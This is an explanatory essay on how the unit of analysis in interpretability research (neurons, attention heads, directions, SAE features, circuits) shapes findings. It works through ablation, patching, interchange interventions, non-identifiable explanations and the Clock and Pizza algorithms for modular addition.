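# How the choice of unit of analysis shapes conclusions in interpretability research

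## What a unit of analysis is and how changing it can change a finding

Interpretability research studies the inside of neural networks to explain how they arrive at their outputs. Current language models have billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and compute millions of other numbers for every passage they process. Nobody can follow all of these one at a time, so researchers start by choosing a unit of analysis, which is whatever they treat as indivisible when they measure, intervene or explain. The unit may be a single number inside the network, a larger component, or a sentence the model writes. Granularity is how fine or coarse the unit is.

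The choice of unit can decide the result. One researcher may test a network's components one at a time and find that no single component matters to a task, while another tests them in pairs and finds a pair on which the task depends entirely. Neither has made a mistake, but either report becomes misleading if it leaves out the unit and says only that "the network" does or does not do something.

### The parts of a transformer

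Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It writes by picking one of the likely tokens, adding it to the text and repeating.

At each token position, the model keeps a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. At the start, this vector encodes little more than the token itself. Each layer in turn then adds its result to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwriting it, a late layer can directly use what an early layer put there. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

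Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to later ones. In "The cat slept because it was tired", a head working at "it" might give most of its weight to the position of "cat" and copy information about the cat to that position of "it". The feed-forward block, or MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"), works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a simple non-linear function (one common choice sets negative values to zero), and compresses the list again before adding the result to the stream. An MLP neuron is one entry in that longer list, and its activation is its value at a given token.

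GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use for experiments, has 12 layers, 144 attention heads and 36,864 MLP neurons. Its residual stream has 768 dimensions. Frontier models are far larger but have much the same kinds of parts.

### Ablation and patching

Researchers in this field rely mostly on two experiments. Suppose a model is given the text "The opposite of hot is" and assigns the next token "cold" a probability of 0.80. A researcher wants to know whether a particular attention head in layer 8 affects that probability.

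In an ablation, she runs the sentence again but replaces the head's output with an uninformative value, such as zero or the head's average output over many unrelated sentences. Say the probability of "cold" drops to 0.20. The head's effect is then 0.60. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey in the journal *Computational Linguistics*, write this quantity, the indirect effect, in a general form:

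$$IE = m(V = v \mid X = x) - m(do(V = v') \mid X = x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $V$ is the unit under test, $v$ is the value $V$ takes naturally, $v'$ is the value that replaces it, and $m$ is whatever the researcher measures, in this case the probability of "cold". The "do" marks a value the experimenter forces on the network.

Patching replaces the head's output with its output from a second sentence. The researcher runs "The opposite of tall is", stores the head's output, and then runs the "hot" sentence with the stored output spliced in. If the model now answers "short", the head was carrying information about which adjective to reverse. If the model still answers "cold", the head may still matter. It may carry the information that the sentence asks for an opposite, which is true of both sentences, so the patch replaced one value with a nearly identical one. Ablation would then show a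 large effect and patching none, and the two results would be consistent. Mueller and colleagues warn that the choice of replacement strongly affects which components look influential.

The unit matters just as much. Suppose the researcher patches the entire residual stream after layer 8, at every position, instead of one head. The model will now answer exactly as it would have answered the "tall" sentence, whichever layer she picks, because everything later in the network depends on the input only through that stream. This is why Mueller and colleagues call a full layer a causal bottleneck. A perfect score for this unit follows from the architecture and is not evidence about how the model handles opposites. If she patches the stream only at the last token, the experiment becomes informative again, because it can show by which layer the adjective has affected the stream there.

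Ablation is also hard to interpret because the rest of the network reacts. When researchers remove one head, others sometimes compensate, so the measured effect can understate what the head normally does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in neuroscience. Suddenly silencing a song region in the zebra finch brain disrupts the song at once because it throws downstream circuits off balance, whereas permanently destroying the region causes only a temporary deficit. An ablation result therefore reflects both the unit and the system's response to losing it.

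### Units that researchers construct

Heads and neurons are part of the network's architecture, but nothing in training forces them to correspond to concepts a person would recognise. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated things. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron sensitive to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. A researcher learns little from knowing that such a neuron is active.

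One response is to look for concepts in combinations of neurons. A direction is a weighted sum of neuron activations, such as 0.6 times one neuron's activation plus 0.8 times another's, with the same weights for every input. Geometrically, it is a line through the space of possible activations, and a subspace is the same idea with several dimensions. According to the popular superposition hypothesis, a network represents many more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others, and having only a few active at a time.

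If that is right, someone has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that researchers train for this purpose. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

where the $d_i$ are directions from a large learned dictionary, $b$ is a constant, and the $f_i$ are activations that are zero or positive. In the standard version, training minimises the reconstruction error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the sum of the $f_i$, which pushes most of them to zero for any given token. Each dictionary entry, with its direction and its activation, is an SAE feature, or "latent" in some papers. The researcher sets $n$, and the list of features depends on that setting.

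An SAE describes what is present at one place in the network, but not how it got there. To help explain how, a transcoder uses the same sparse form but is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. Researchers can then trace a computation through the transcoder's features instead of the MLP's neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of several later layers.

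Researchers also combine units into circuits. A circuit is a subgraph of the model, containing the components and connections that researchers propose are responsible for one task. Each connection, or edge, represents one component's output feeding into another. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how closely the remainder reproduces the full model's behaviour, a property called faithfulness. The nodes may be heads, neurons or SAE features, and this choice can produce quite different circuits for the same task.

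An attribution graph is similar but covers a single prompt. Its nodes are the transcoder features active at each token, the input tokens, the candidate output tokens, and error terms for whatever the transcoder does not reproduce. Each edge has a number measuring how much one node directly contributed to another. Researchers compute these numbers with the attention pattern fixed at its values on that prompt, so the graph shows what information the attention heads moved but doesn't explain why they attended where they did.

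The remaining units are stretches of text. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before their answer, and researchers may divide it into tokens, sentences or paragraphs. The token is the natural unit for the network, which computes once per token, but a single token rarely expresses a thought. A step is one move in a longer task, such as a line of calculation or one command the model issues on a computer. An episode covers everything the model reads, writes and does from the start of a task to its end. Because models generate text partly at random, researchers often sample many continuations from a chosen point, called rollouts. The unit is then the distribution of texts the model might have written.

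### Two small cases in which the unit misleads

Suppose a network has two neurons, A and B, each independently on (1) or off (0) with equal probability. The output is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of them is on.

| A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Together, the two neurons determine the output completely, but a researcher who studies A alone finds that the output is 1 half the time whether A is on or off. The covariance is P(A = 1 and output = 1) − P(A = 1) × P(output = 1) = 1/4 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 0. It is also zero for B and, because covariances add, for every weighted sum of the two. A study that looks only at correlations would therefore still miss the relationship if it moved from neurons to directions. The value of A + B does determine the output, which is 1 exactly when the sum is 1, but correlation measures only a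 steady rise or fall.

Ablation does somewhat better here, depending on what the researcher records. If she sets A to 0, the output becomes a copy of B, so it flips in the half of cases where A had been on. But the average output is 1/2 both before and after, so a researcher who records only the average will conclude that A has no effect.

Hu and colleagues cite a similar result from the brain. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex, researchers excluded every neuron that was individually selective for a task's variables and could still read out those variables from the remaining neurons as a population. Hu and colleagues also cite work on artificial networks in which manipulating single interpretable neurons did affect behaviour, so single neurons are not always the wrong unit.

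In the second case, the finding depends on which prompts one averages over. A model answers two equally common kinds of prompt. On the first kind, head 1 adds 2 points to the score of the right answer and head 2 adds nothing. On the second kind, the reverse is true. The heads never contribute equally on any single prompt, but each adds 1 point on average over the whole set, so a report might reasonably conclude that they share the work equally.

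In a second model, each head adds 1 point every time, so the averages are the same as in the first. Ablating head 1 lowers the mean score from 2 to 1 in both models. In the first model, half the scores fall to 0 and the other half stay at 2, while in the second they all fall to 1. If a right answer needs at least half a point, the ablation makes half of the first model's answers wrong and none of the second's. If it needs a point and a half, half of the first model's answers are still wrong, but so are all of the second's. The average effect is the same in both models, so it is not enough to predict whether a particular answer will be right after the ablation.

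Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for real models in *Position*, a paper on causal inference in interpretability. They argue that ablation and patching support claims about how an edit changes some measure over a set of prompts, but that claims about what would have happened on one particular prompt need stronger evidence. In their running example, changing a layer's activations raises the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests. The researcher can then say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not yet that she has found the refusal mechanism or knows which change would have stopped a given successful attack. In the toy model, one can easily get the evidence for individual prompts by ablating each head prompt by prompt and looking at the scores before averaging them.

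Social scientists encountered both problems decades before transformers existed. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), W. S. Robinson used the 1930 US census to correlate being Black with being illiterate. The correlation was 0.203 among individuals, 0.773 across the percentages for the 48 states, and 0.946 across those for the Census Bureau's nine divisions. For foreign birth and illiteracy the sign changed, from 0.118 among individuals to −0.526 across states and −0.619 across divisions. A state's percentages show how many residents are immigrants and how many are illiterate, but not how many are both, so Robinson concluded that correlations between areas cannot be used in place of correlations between persons. Geographers face a related problem even when they want to study areas themselves, because the boundaries could have been drawn elsewhere. *The Modifiable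 Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)* (Wong, 2004) traces the problem's name to Openshaw and Taylor in 1979 and its discovery, in part, to Gehlke and Biehl in 1934. Results can change with the size of the units and with the placement of their borders. *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science* (Lee, Rogers and Soifer, 2025) demonstrates both effects in simulated data, where one variable had a negative association with the outcome at single locations and a positive one under most ways of grouping them.

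### How the field has framed the choice

Interpretability papers often leave their basic units undefined, according to Mueller and colleagues, and earlier surveys sorted the literature by method. Theirs sorts it by unit. They use the word "mediator", from the statistics of causation, for anything inside the network that passes on part of the influence of the input on the output. They then ask what makes one type of mediator better than another, and propose these criteria:

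- sparsity: the explanation uses as little of the network as possible
- generality: it covers as wide a range of inputs as possible
- selectivity: it explains the behaviour in question and little else
- faithfulness: it stays true to what the original model does
- human understandability, which they consider the hardest to measure

The last item matters less when a researcher already has a hypothesis to verify, or only wants to locate an ability in order to edit it. No unit is best on every criterion, as their comparison shows.

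| Unit | How many there are | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer, or whole MLP or attention output | A few per layer | Easy to search, general | Hard to interpret, not selective |
| Attention head | Far fewer than neurons | Easy to list, tracks relations between tokens | Almost always has several functions |
| Neuron | Layers × width of the vector | Fine-grained, still possible to list | Often responds to unrelated concepts |
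| Set of neurons | Exponential in the number of neurons | Can capture a concept spread over neurons | Too many to search, may still miss the concept |
| Subspace of several dimensions | Infinite | Selective, expressive | Needs a prior hypothesis and matched pairs of inputs |
| Single direction, including SAE features | Infinite | Sparse, selective, easier to read | Needs training, may be less faithful to the model |

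The column of numbers explains much of the field's history. A researcher can test all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in an afternoon. Its MLP neurons form 2 to the power 36,864 possible sets, a number with about 11,000 digits, and directions cannot be listed at all. Searching for directions therefore requires an optimisation procedure, which can pick up structure that the model does not use. Mueller and colleagues also observe that software influences the choice of unit. Some popular libraries make it easy to intervene on neurons, heads and layers, while another specialises in subspaces. Convenience is probably one reason researchers choose a unit, though I suspect few papers would list it.

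Joshi and colleagues find that interpretability papers use the word "feature" for individual neurons, linear directions, entries in an SAE's dictionary and the nodes of a circuit, so readers can't tell from the word alone which unit a study analyzed. "The model has a feature for refusal" can mean that one neuron responds to harmful requests, that a direction separates refusals from other answers, or that a particular SAE's dictionary has an entry for refusals. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) add in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes refers to a thing inside the network and sometimes to the property of the input that this thing represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Two studies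 can therefore agree that a model represents the bridge but disagree about what inside the model represents it.

Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without assuming that only one of these levels is real. A neuron's firing is a simple event at one level, but at a lower level it has its own mechanism, the opening and closing of ion channels. On this view, the right unit depends on whether the researcher wants to control outputs, understand generalisation or detect deception. That seems right, but it leaves open what to do when accounts at two levels make incompatible predictions, or when several accounts at the same level fit equally well.

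Hu and colleagues suggest, more practically, that researchers treat the unit as a hypothesis and test it at the neighbouring levels. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the computation survives in the wider population without it, and one who finds a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons suffice to produce the behaviour. Experience with maps suggests caution about relying on a single check. Lee and colleagues found that results vary so unpredictably between groupings that agreement at one alternative unit is weak reassurance, and they put more trust in a theoretical reason for choosing the unit. But political scientists can usually only regroup existing records, whereas interpretability researchers can change the network at the finer unit and see whether the coarser account correctly predicts the result. Researchers call a simpler algorithm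 a causal abstraction of the network when it predicts the effects of such changes to the matching parts of the network.

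## Small networks in which every explanation can be counted

A network that computes exclusive-or needs only a handful of neurons, so a computer can search it for every possible circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks of this size to ask whether the usual tests in interpretability single out one explanation of a behaviour. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. By analogy, they call an explanation identifiable if no incompatible explanation passes the same tests.

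Méloux and colleagues define an explanation as an algorithm together with the place in the network where it runs. In the "where-then-what" strategy, researchers first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then work out what its parts compute. In the "what-then-where" strategy, they start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for neurons that behave like its variables. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if both come from the same strategy but give different algorithms or different places. This excludes harmless disagreements in which one account describes neurons and another describes layers.

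### Finding a circuit and then interpreting it

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They listed every circuit, ran each one with all other neurons and connections deleted, and kept the 85 that still computed exclusive-or without error. To interpret a circuit, they looked for a cut-off for each neuron, counting activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0, such that the neuron's 0s and 1s matched some logic gate applied to the neurons feeding it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 such interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

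That total overstates the disagreement, partly because a circuit and the same circuit with a harmless extra connection count as two circuits. The interpretations also overlap. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another network of the same size, so readers can see where the 24 come from.

Some of the differences between interpretations are real. One neuron in the second hidden layer is least active when both inputs are on, more active when both are off, and most active when exactly one is on. It computes "not both on" if the cut-off is low and "exactly one on", which is the answer to the problem, if the cut-off is high. The interpretations therefore differ on whether the network has solved the problem by this point, because each reduces the neuron's three levels of activity to two.

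Other differences are almost entirely differences in wording. In half of the interpretations, one neuron in the first hidden layer computes "not both on" and another computes "both off". A later neuron takes these two as input, and its gate may be either "at least one of them is 1" or "copy the first". These gates differ only when the first neuron is 0 and the second is 1, which can't happen because the network's inputs would have to be both on and both off at once. Grouping the 24 interpretations by their cut-offs alone leaves six, so there is still no single explanation.

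An experimenter could still produce the impossible combination by taking one neuron's activation from a run with both inputs on and the other's from a run with both inputs off, then seeing what the later neuron does. The algorithm-first strategy depends on this experiment, which is not part of the circuit-first strategy.

### Interchange interventions, worked by hand

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general theory behind this kind of test. An alignment assigns each variable of an algorithm a group of neurons and a rule for converting their activations into the variable's value. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment if changing a variable always has the same effect as changing its neurons to match.

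Geiger and colleagues prove that every alignment is a combination of three operations: ignoring some neurons, merging several neurons into one variable, and merging several values into one. All three are choices of unit. The paper illustrates the third with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson wrongly suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one.

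The standard test is the interchange intervention, which is patching with a prediction attached. A researcher patches one group of neurons from a source input into a run on a base input, does the same to the matching variable in the algorithm, and compares the two answers. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of cases in which the answers agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,\,s} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{G \leftarrow G(s)}(b) = A_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b)\,\big]$$

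Here the base input $b$ and the source input $s$ each range over all $n$ inputs, $N$ is the network, $G$ is the group of neurons, $A$ is the algorithm, and $V$ is the matching variable. The bracket equals 1 when the answers agree and 0 otherwise.

One exclusive-or network has two hidden neurons, $h_1 = A + B$ and $h_2 = \max(0, A + B - 1)$. It outputs 1 if $h_1 - 2h_2$ is above 0.5.

| A | B | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_1 - 2h_2$ | Answer |
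|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One candidate algorithm computes P, which is "A or B", and Q, which is "A and B", and answers 1 if P is true and Q is false. In this alignment, P corresponds to $h_1$ and Q to $h_2$. Suppose the base is (1, 1), the source is (0, 1), and $h_2$ is swapped. The network keeps $h_1 = 2$ from the base and receives $h_2 = 0$ from the source, so the total is 2 and the answer is 1. In the algorithm, P stays true and Q becomes false, so the answer is also 1. The answers agree for all 16 pairs of inputs, whether one swaps $h_2$ and Q or $h_1$ and P, so both variables have an IIA of 1.

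Another algorithm counts the inputs that are on and outputs 1 if the count is 1. The obvious place for the count is $h_1$, which equals A + B on every input. But with the same base and source, swapping $h_1$ gives $1 - 2 = -1$, so the network outputs 0, while the algorithm now has a count of 1 and outputs 1. Over all 16 pairs, the IIA is 11/16, or about 0.69. The interchange shows that the network doesn't use $h_1$ as a counter, which a researcher couldn't tell from the neuron's values alone.

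The counting algorithm passes if the unit is both neurons together. Swapping both replaces everything the output depends on, so the network outputs the source's answer, as the algorithm does. An algorithm that finishes the whole computation in this layer would pass for the same reason. The two neurons are another causal bottleneck, so the perfect score follows from the architecture.

For their main exclusive-or network, Méloux and colleagues tried two candidate algorithms on every set of neurons. Both algorithms aligned perfectly, with 159 alignments in total at an IIA of 1, after discarding those that a broader alignment already covered. For the network with the 24 listed interpretations, they tried all 56 formulas for exclusive-or up to a certain depth. Four aligned perfectly, in 12 places altogether. Two of the four differ only in which of a neuron's values they label "true", so here too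 the count is somewhat inflated. The other 52 formulas failed the test. With neurons as the permitted units, the test excludes most candidates but is too weak to single one out.

### How the counts change with size and training

Larger networks have many more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700. The circuit figures are lower bounds, because the search covered only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

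Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs lowered the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. The alignment counts barely changed.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could enumerate circuits only in its last few layers, which they had made three neurons wide, and found 3,209 that worked. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these. The narrow layers make this network rather artificial, so the result is weak evidence about language models, but there is also some direct evidence. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in pretrained language models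 and found that alternatives were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found non-unique circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

### When any algorithm fits any network

All of these alignments used neurons or sets of neurons. Many researchers now look for variables in directions and subspaces instead, which they find with an alignment map. The map is an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. Researchers swap some of these coordinates between two runs, convert the result back into activations, and let the network continue. In distributed alignment search, a common method, they train the map to make the network's answers after these swaps match the algorithm's. The map is usually linear, so the units are directions and subspaces.

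The definition of causal abstraction does not require a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any invertible function, under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it.

The exclusive-or network shows how this can happen. If we give B slightly more weight, so that $h_1 = A + 1.1B$, the answers stay the same, but each of the four inputs now produces a different pair of hidden values. We then choose an algorithm that looks nothing like the network's arithmetic. It copies A into a variable V and answers 1 if V differs from B.

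The researcher defines two new coordinates, $u$ and $r$, each of which numbers the inputs from 1 to 4. The input (0, 0) becomes $u = 1, r = 1$, the input (0, 1) becomes $u = 2, r = 2$, and so on. She declares $u$ to be the unit that holds V. Swapping $u$ from the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 0) gives $u = 3, r = 1$. No input produces this combination, so she can choose which hidden values it converts back to. The algorithm outputs 1 when V = 1 and B = 0, so she picks a pair of hidden values for which the network outputs 1. She fills in all 12 mixed combinations this way. The IIA is 1 because she copied the algorithm's outputs into the map.

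This result requires very little of the network. Its layers must keep different inputs distinct, and some hidden state must lead to each possible answer. The trick fails in the original version of the toy network because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical hidden values, so no map can recover which input was on. The inputs must also be countable, as texts are, and the network must solve the task and have enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in order. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost surely keep different inputs distinct.

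Proving that such a map exists doesn't guarantee that training can find it, but in practice training often did. The researchers compared three kinds of map: one that leaves neurons as they are, a linear one, and a non-linear one that is itself a small neural network. In one experiment, they trained a network on a logical task of the form "(a and b) or (b and c)" and forced its second layer to hold the two bracketed terms, so they knew which algorithm it used. With neurons or linear maps as units, that algorithm scored perfectly, while the rival "b and (a or c)" scored about 0.75. With non-linear maps the difference almost vanished, so the more flexible unit barely distinguished the algorithm they had built in from its rival.

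Their results for untrained models are even more striking. Small networks with random weights reached an IIA above 80% on a task where the answer is yes if two pairs of objects both match or both don't. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of language models with public training checkpoints, on sentences such as "Ana and Ben went home. Ben gave the key to", where the right continuation is "Ana". The algorithm's one variable records the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps aligned it perfectly with randomly initialised models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, although the two smallest sizes fail the task even after full training. The map had evidently learned to do the task itself, using the model only as a store of distinguishable states.

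The problem with choosing a unit is most extreme when a researcher may define the unit however she likes after seeing the algorithm. The claim that "the network implements this algorithm" then rules nothing out.

### Ways to narrow the choice, and what they cost

Restricting the units to architectural parts, such as neurons and attention heads, removes the need to train a map, so nobody can hide an algorithm in the map. But these units miss any concept that is spread over several neurons, and Méloux and colleagues found their thousands of explanations under this same restriction.

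Linear maps are a compromise. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear IIA rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did, while a sufficiently complex non-linear map scored near 1 from the start. This favours linear maps, although the researchers say they cannot turn the intuition into a formal argument. A linear search will miss whatever a network encodes non-linearly, but this may matter little for language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes clearly non-linear representations in small recurrent networks, but reports no known causal variable of this kind in a pretrained large language model.

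Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records the gender of a sentence's subject, −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman". The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Suppose a separate direction controls whether the verb is singular (−0.5) or plural (+0.5). A linear map can choose the direction halfway between the neuron's direction and this one. The base sentence has "man" and a singular verb, (−1, −0.5), and the source has "woman" and a singular verb, (+1, −0.5). Replacing the base's component along the halfway direction with the source's moves the base to (0, +0.5), and "is" becomes "are". The model now appears to inflect its verbs for gender. The researchers found features of this kind in real models, in both syntactic agreement and two-digit addition. Each pairs a direction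 that only distinguishes inputs with one that steers outputs. So a high IIA is weaker evidence than it looks, even for a linear unit.

Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation that works. This would exclude the serial-number map, which is little more than a lookup table. But it is hard to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Researchers who train probes, small classifiers that read a property off a network's activations, argued for years about how much complexity to allow in a probe, and according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled it. Simplicity didn't single out one explanation in the exclusive-or networks either. Méloux and colleagues ask whether one should dismiss a quite different explanation because it involves one more node.

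Testing on new inputs looks more promising to me than either of these, because it penalises a lookup table without forbidding non-linear units. The untrained Pythia models passed when tested on sentences the map hadn't seen, but those sentences reused names from its training data. When Sutter and colleagues gave the 410-million-parameter model entirely new names, the alignment with the untrained version collapsed. With the trained version, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear one reasonably well.

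But someone has to think of the right split, and an ordinary held-out test set would have missed the problem. The test also cannot distinguish between algorithms that both generalise, like the two that non-linear maps failed to separate in the logical task. It is of little use for exclusive-or itself, which has only four inputs.

Finally, researchers can accept several explanations as equally valid. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If the aim is to predict or control a network, any explanation that makes this possible may be good enough. Joshi and colleagues suggest a more disciplined version, in which researchers report the equivalence class, meaning all the hypotheses that the experiments so far cannot tell apart, along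 with the interventions that define it. They compare such hypotheses to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

The comparison with mechanics is limited because the physicists' formulations predict the same result for every experiment, while two explanations of a network may predict different results for the next one. For example, patching could distinguish the gates that differed only on an impossible combination of values. Treating such explanations as interchangeable can therefore be a mistake with practical consequences. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which examines explanations that people file as evidence, tested whether its alternative circuits were functionally interchangeable and found that they were not.

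## Modular addition: two algorithms or one

Exclusive-or is addition modulo 2, because 1 + 1 wraps around to 0. Researchers have closely studied networks trained on addition modulo larger numbers, and have disagreed about whether these networks learn one algorithm or several.

In modular addition, a network reads two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each from 0 to $n - 1$, and outputs the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by $n$. With $n = 59$, which most of the work below uses, 40 + 30 gives 70 − 59 = 11. The network starts with 59 unrelated tokens and has to learn a vector for each, called its embedding. After training, these embeddings often lie on circles. On a circle of frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at

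$$E_a = (\cos\theta_a, \sin\theta_a), \qquad \theta_a = \frac{2\pi k a}{n}$$

With $k = 1$, the numbers run once around the circle in order, like the hours on a clock. With $k = 17$, each number is 17 places further around than the one before. Networks typically use several circles at once.

### Adding angles and adding vectors

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer and concluded that it adds the two angles. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this algorithm the Clock and described an alternative, the Pizza.

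The Clock multiplies coordinates of the two embeddings to get the point at the summed angle:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$
$$\sin(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

It then gives each candidate answer $c$ a score, or logit, of $\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$, which is highest for the right answer. Attention can do this multiplication because it weights one input by a number that depends on another.

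The Pizza averages the two vectors instead:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\tfrac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{\theta_a + \theta_b}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\theta_a + \theta_b}{2}\Big)$$

This midpoint lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so each answer owns a pair of opposite slices. The line is at half the answer's angle, and the network still has to double it. Absolute values can do this approximately, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and MLP neurons compute absolute values easily. The score becomes

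$$\Big|\cos\tfrac{\theta_a - \theta_b}{2}\Big|\,\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$$

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. For example, 40 + 30 and 50 + 20 both equal 11 modulo 59. On a circle with $k = 1$, each step is 360/59, or about 6.1 degrees. For the first pair, the Clock adds 244.1 and 183.1 degrees and wraps around to 67.1 degrees, the position of 11. The Pizza's midpoint is 0.862 from the centre for the first pair, but only 0.027 for the second, whose numbers are almost opposite each other.

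| Pair | Clock score for 11 | Clock score for 12 | Pizza score for 11 | Pizza score for 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.862 | 0.857 |
| 50, 20 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.0266 | 0.0265 |

On this circle, the Pizza algorithm gives 11 and 12 almost the same score for the second pair. Adding scores from other circles separates them, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on the next. The Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues examined relied mainly on frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Adding the Pizza scores for those three raises the lead of 11 over 12 from 0.00015 to about 0.94.

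### The evidence for two circuits

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers, Model A with constant attention and Model B with ordinary attention. Constant attention gives both positions the same weight whatever the input, so Model A can only add the two embeddings before the MLP.

One test, gradient symmetricity, compares the effects on the output of small changes to each of the two embeddings. If a network starts by adding the embeddings, the two effects are the same. Their average similarity was 99.37% in Model A and 33.36% in Model B. A second test, distance irrelevance, measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference $a - b$, relative to its variation over all pairs. This value should be low for a Pizza network. It was 0.17 in Model A and 0.85 in Model B.

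The researchers also kept only one circle of the embeddings at a time. The Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in Model A's scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. Model A's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a - b$, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

Many networks trained with attention set at points between the two extremes showed a fairly sharp transition from Pizza to Clock. "The Clock and the Pizza" concluded that small changes in design can lead a network to a different algorithm. This counts against the universality hypothesis, the idea that similar networks trained on similar data develop similar circuits. If the hypothesis fails even for a task as simple as addition modulo 59, an explanation of one language model may be of little use in understanding another.

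Even in these experiments, the architecture did not fully determine which algorithm a network learned. A wider transformer with full attention met both criteria for a Pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. Zhong and colleagues also suggested that some networks were hybrids, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

### Grouping neurons by frequency

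Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined these architectures in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, this time studying all the MLP neurons that share a frequency as one object.

To find the groups, they recorded each neuron's preactivation, its value before the non-linear function, for all $59^2 = 3{,}481$ input pairs. A Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves, then gave the neuron's main frequency. Earlier work had found that neurons in the first MLP layer are close to a simple form:

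$$N(a,b) = \cos(\theta_a + \phi^L) + \cos(\theta_b + \phi^R)$$

The phases $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ determine which value of each input excites the neuron most. The theorem concerns the matrix $X$, with one row per input pair and one column per neuron in the group. It assumes that the two phases have the same probability distribution and vary continuously across neurons. Then, with probability 1:

- If $\phi^L = \phi^R$ in every neuron, $X$ has rank 2, and each row depends only on $(\cos\theta_a + \cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a + \sin\theta_b)$. These points fill a disc.
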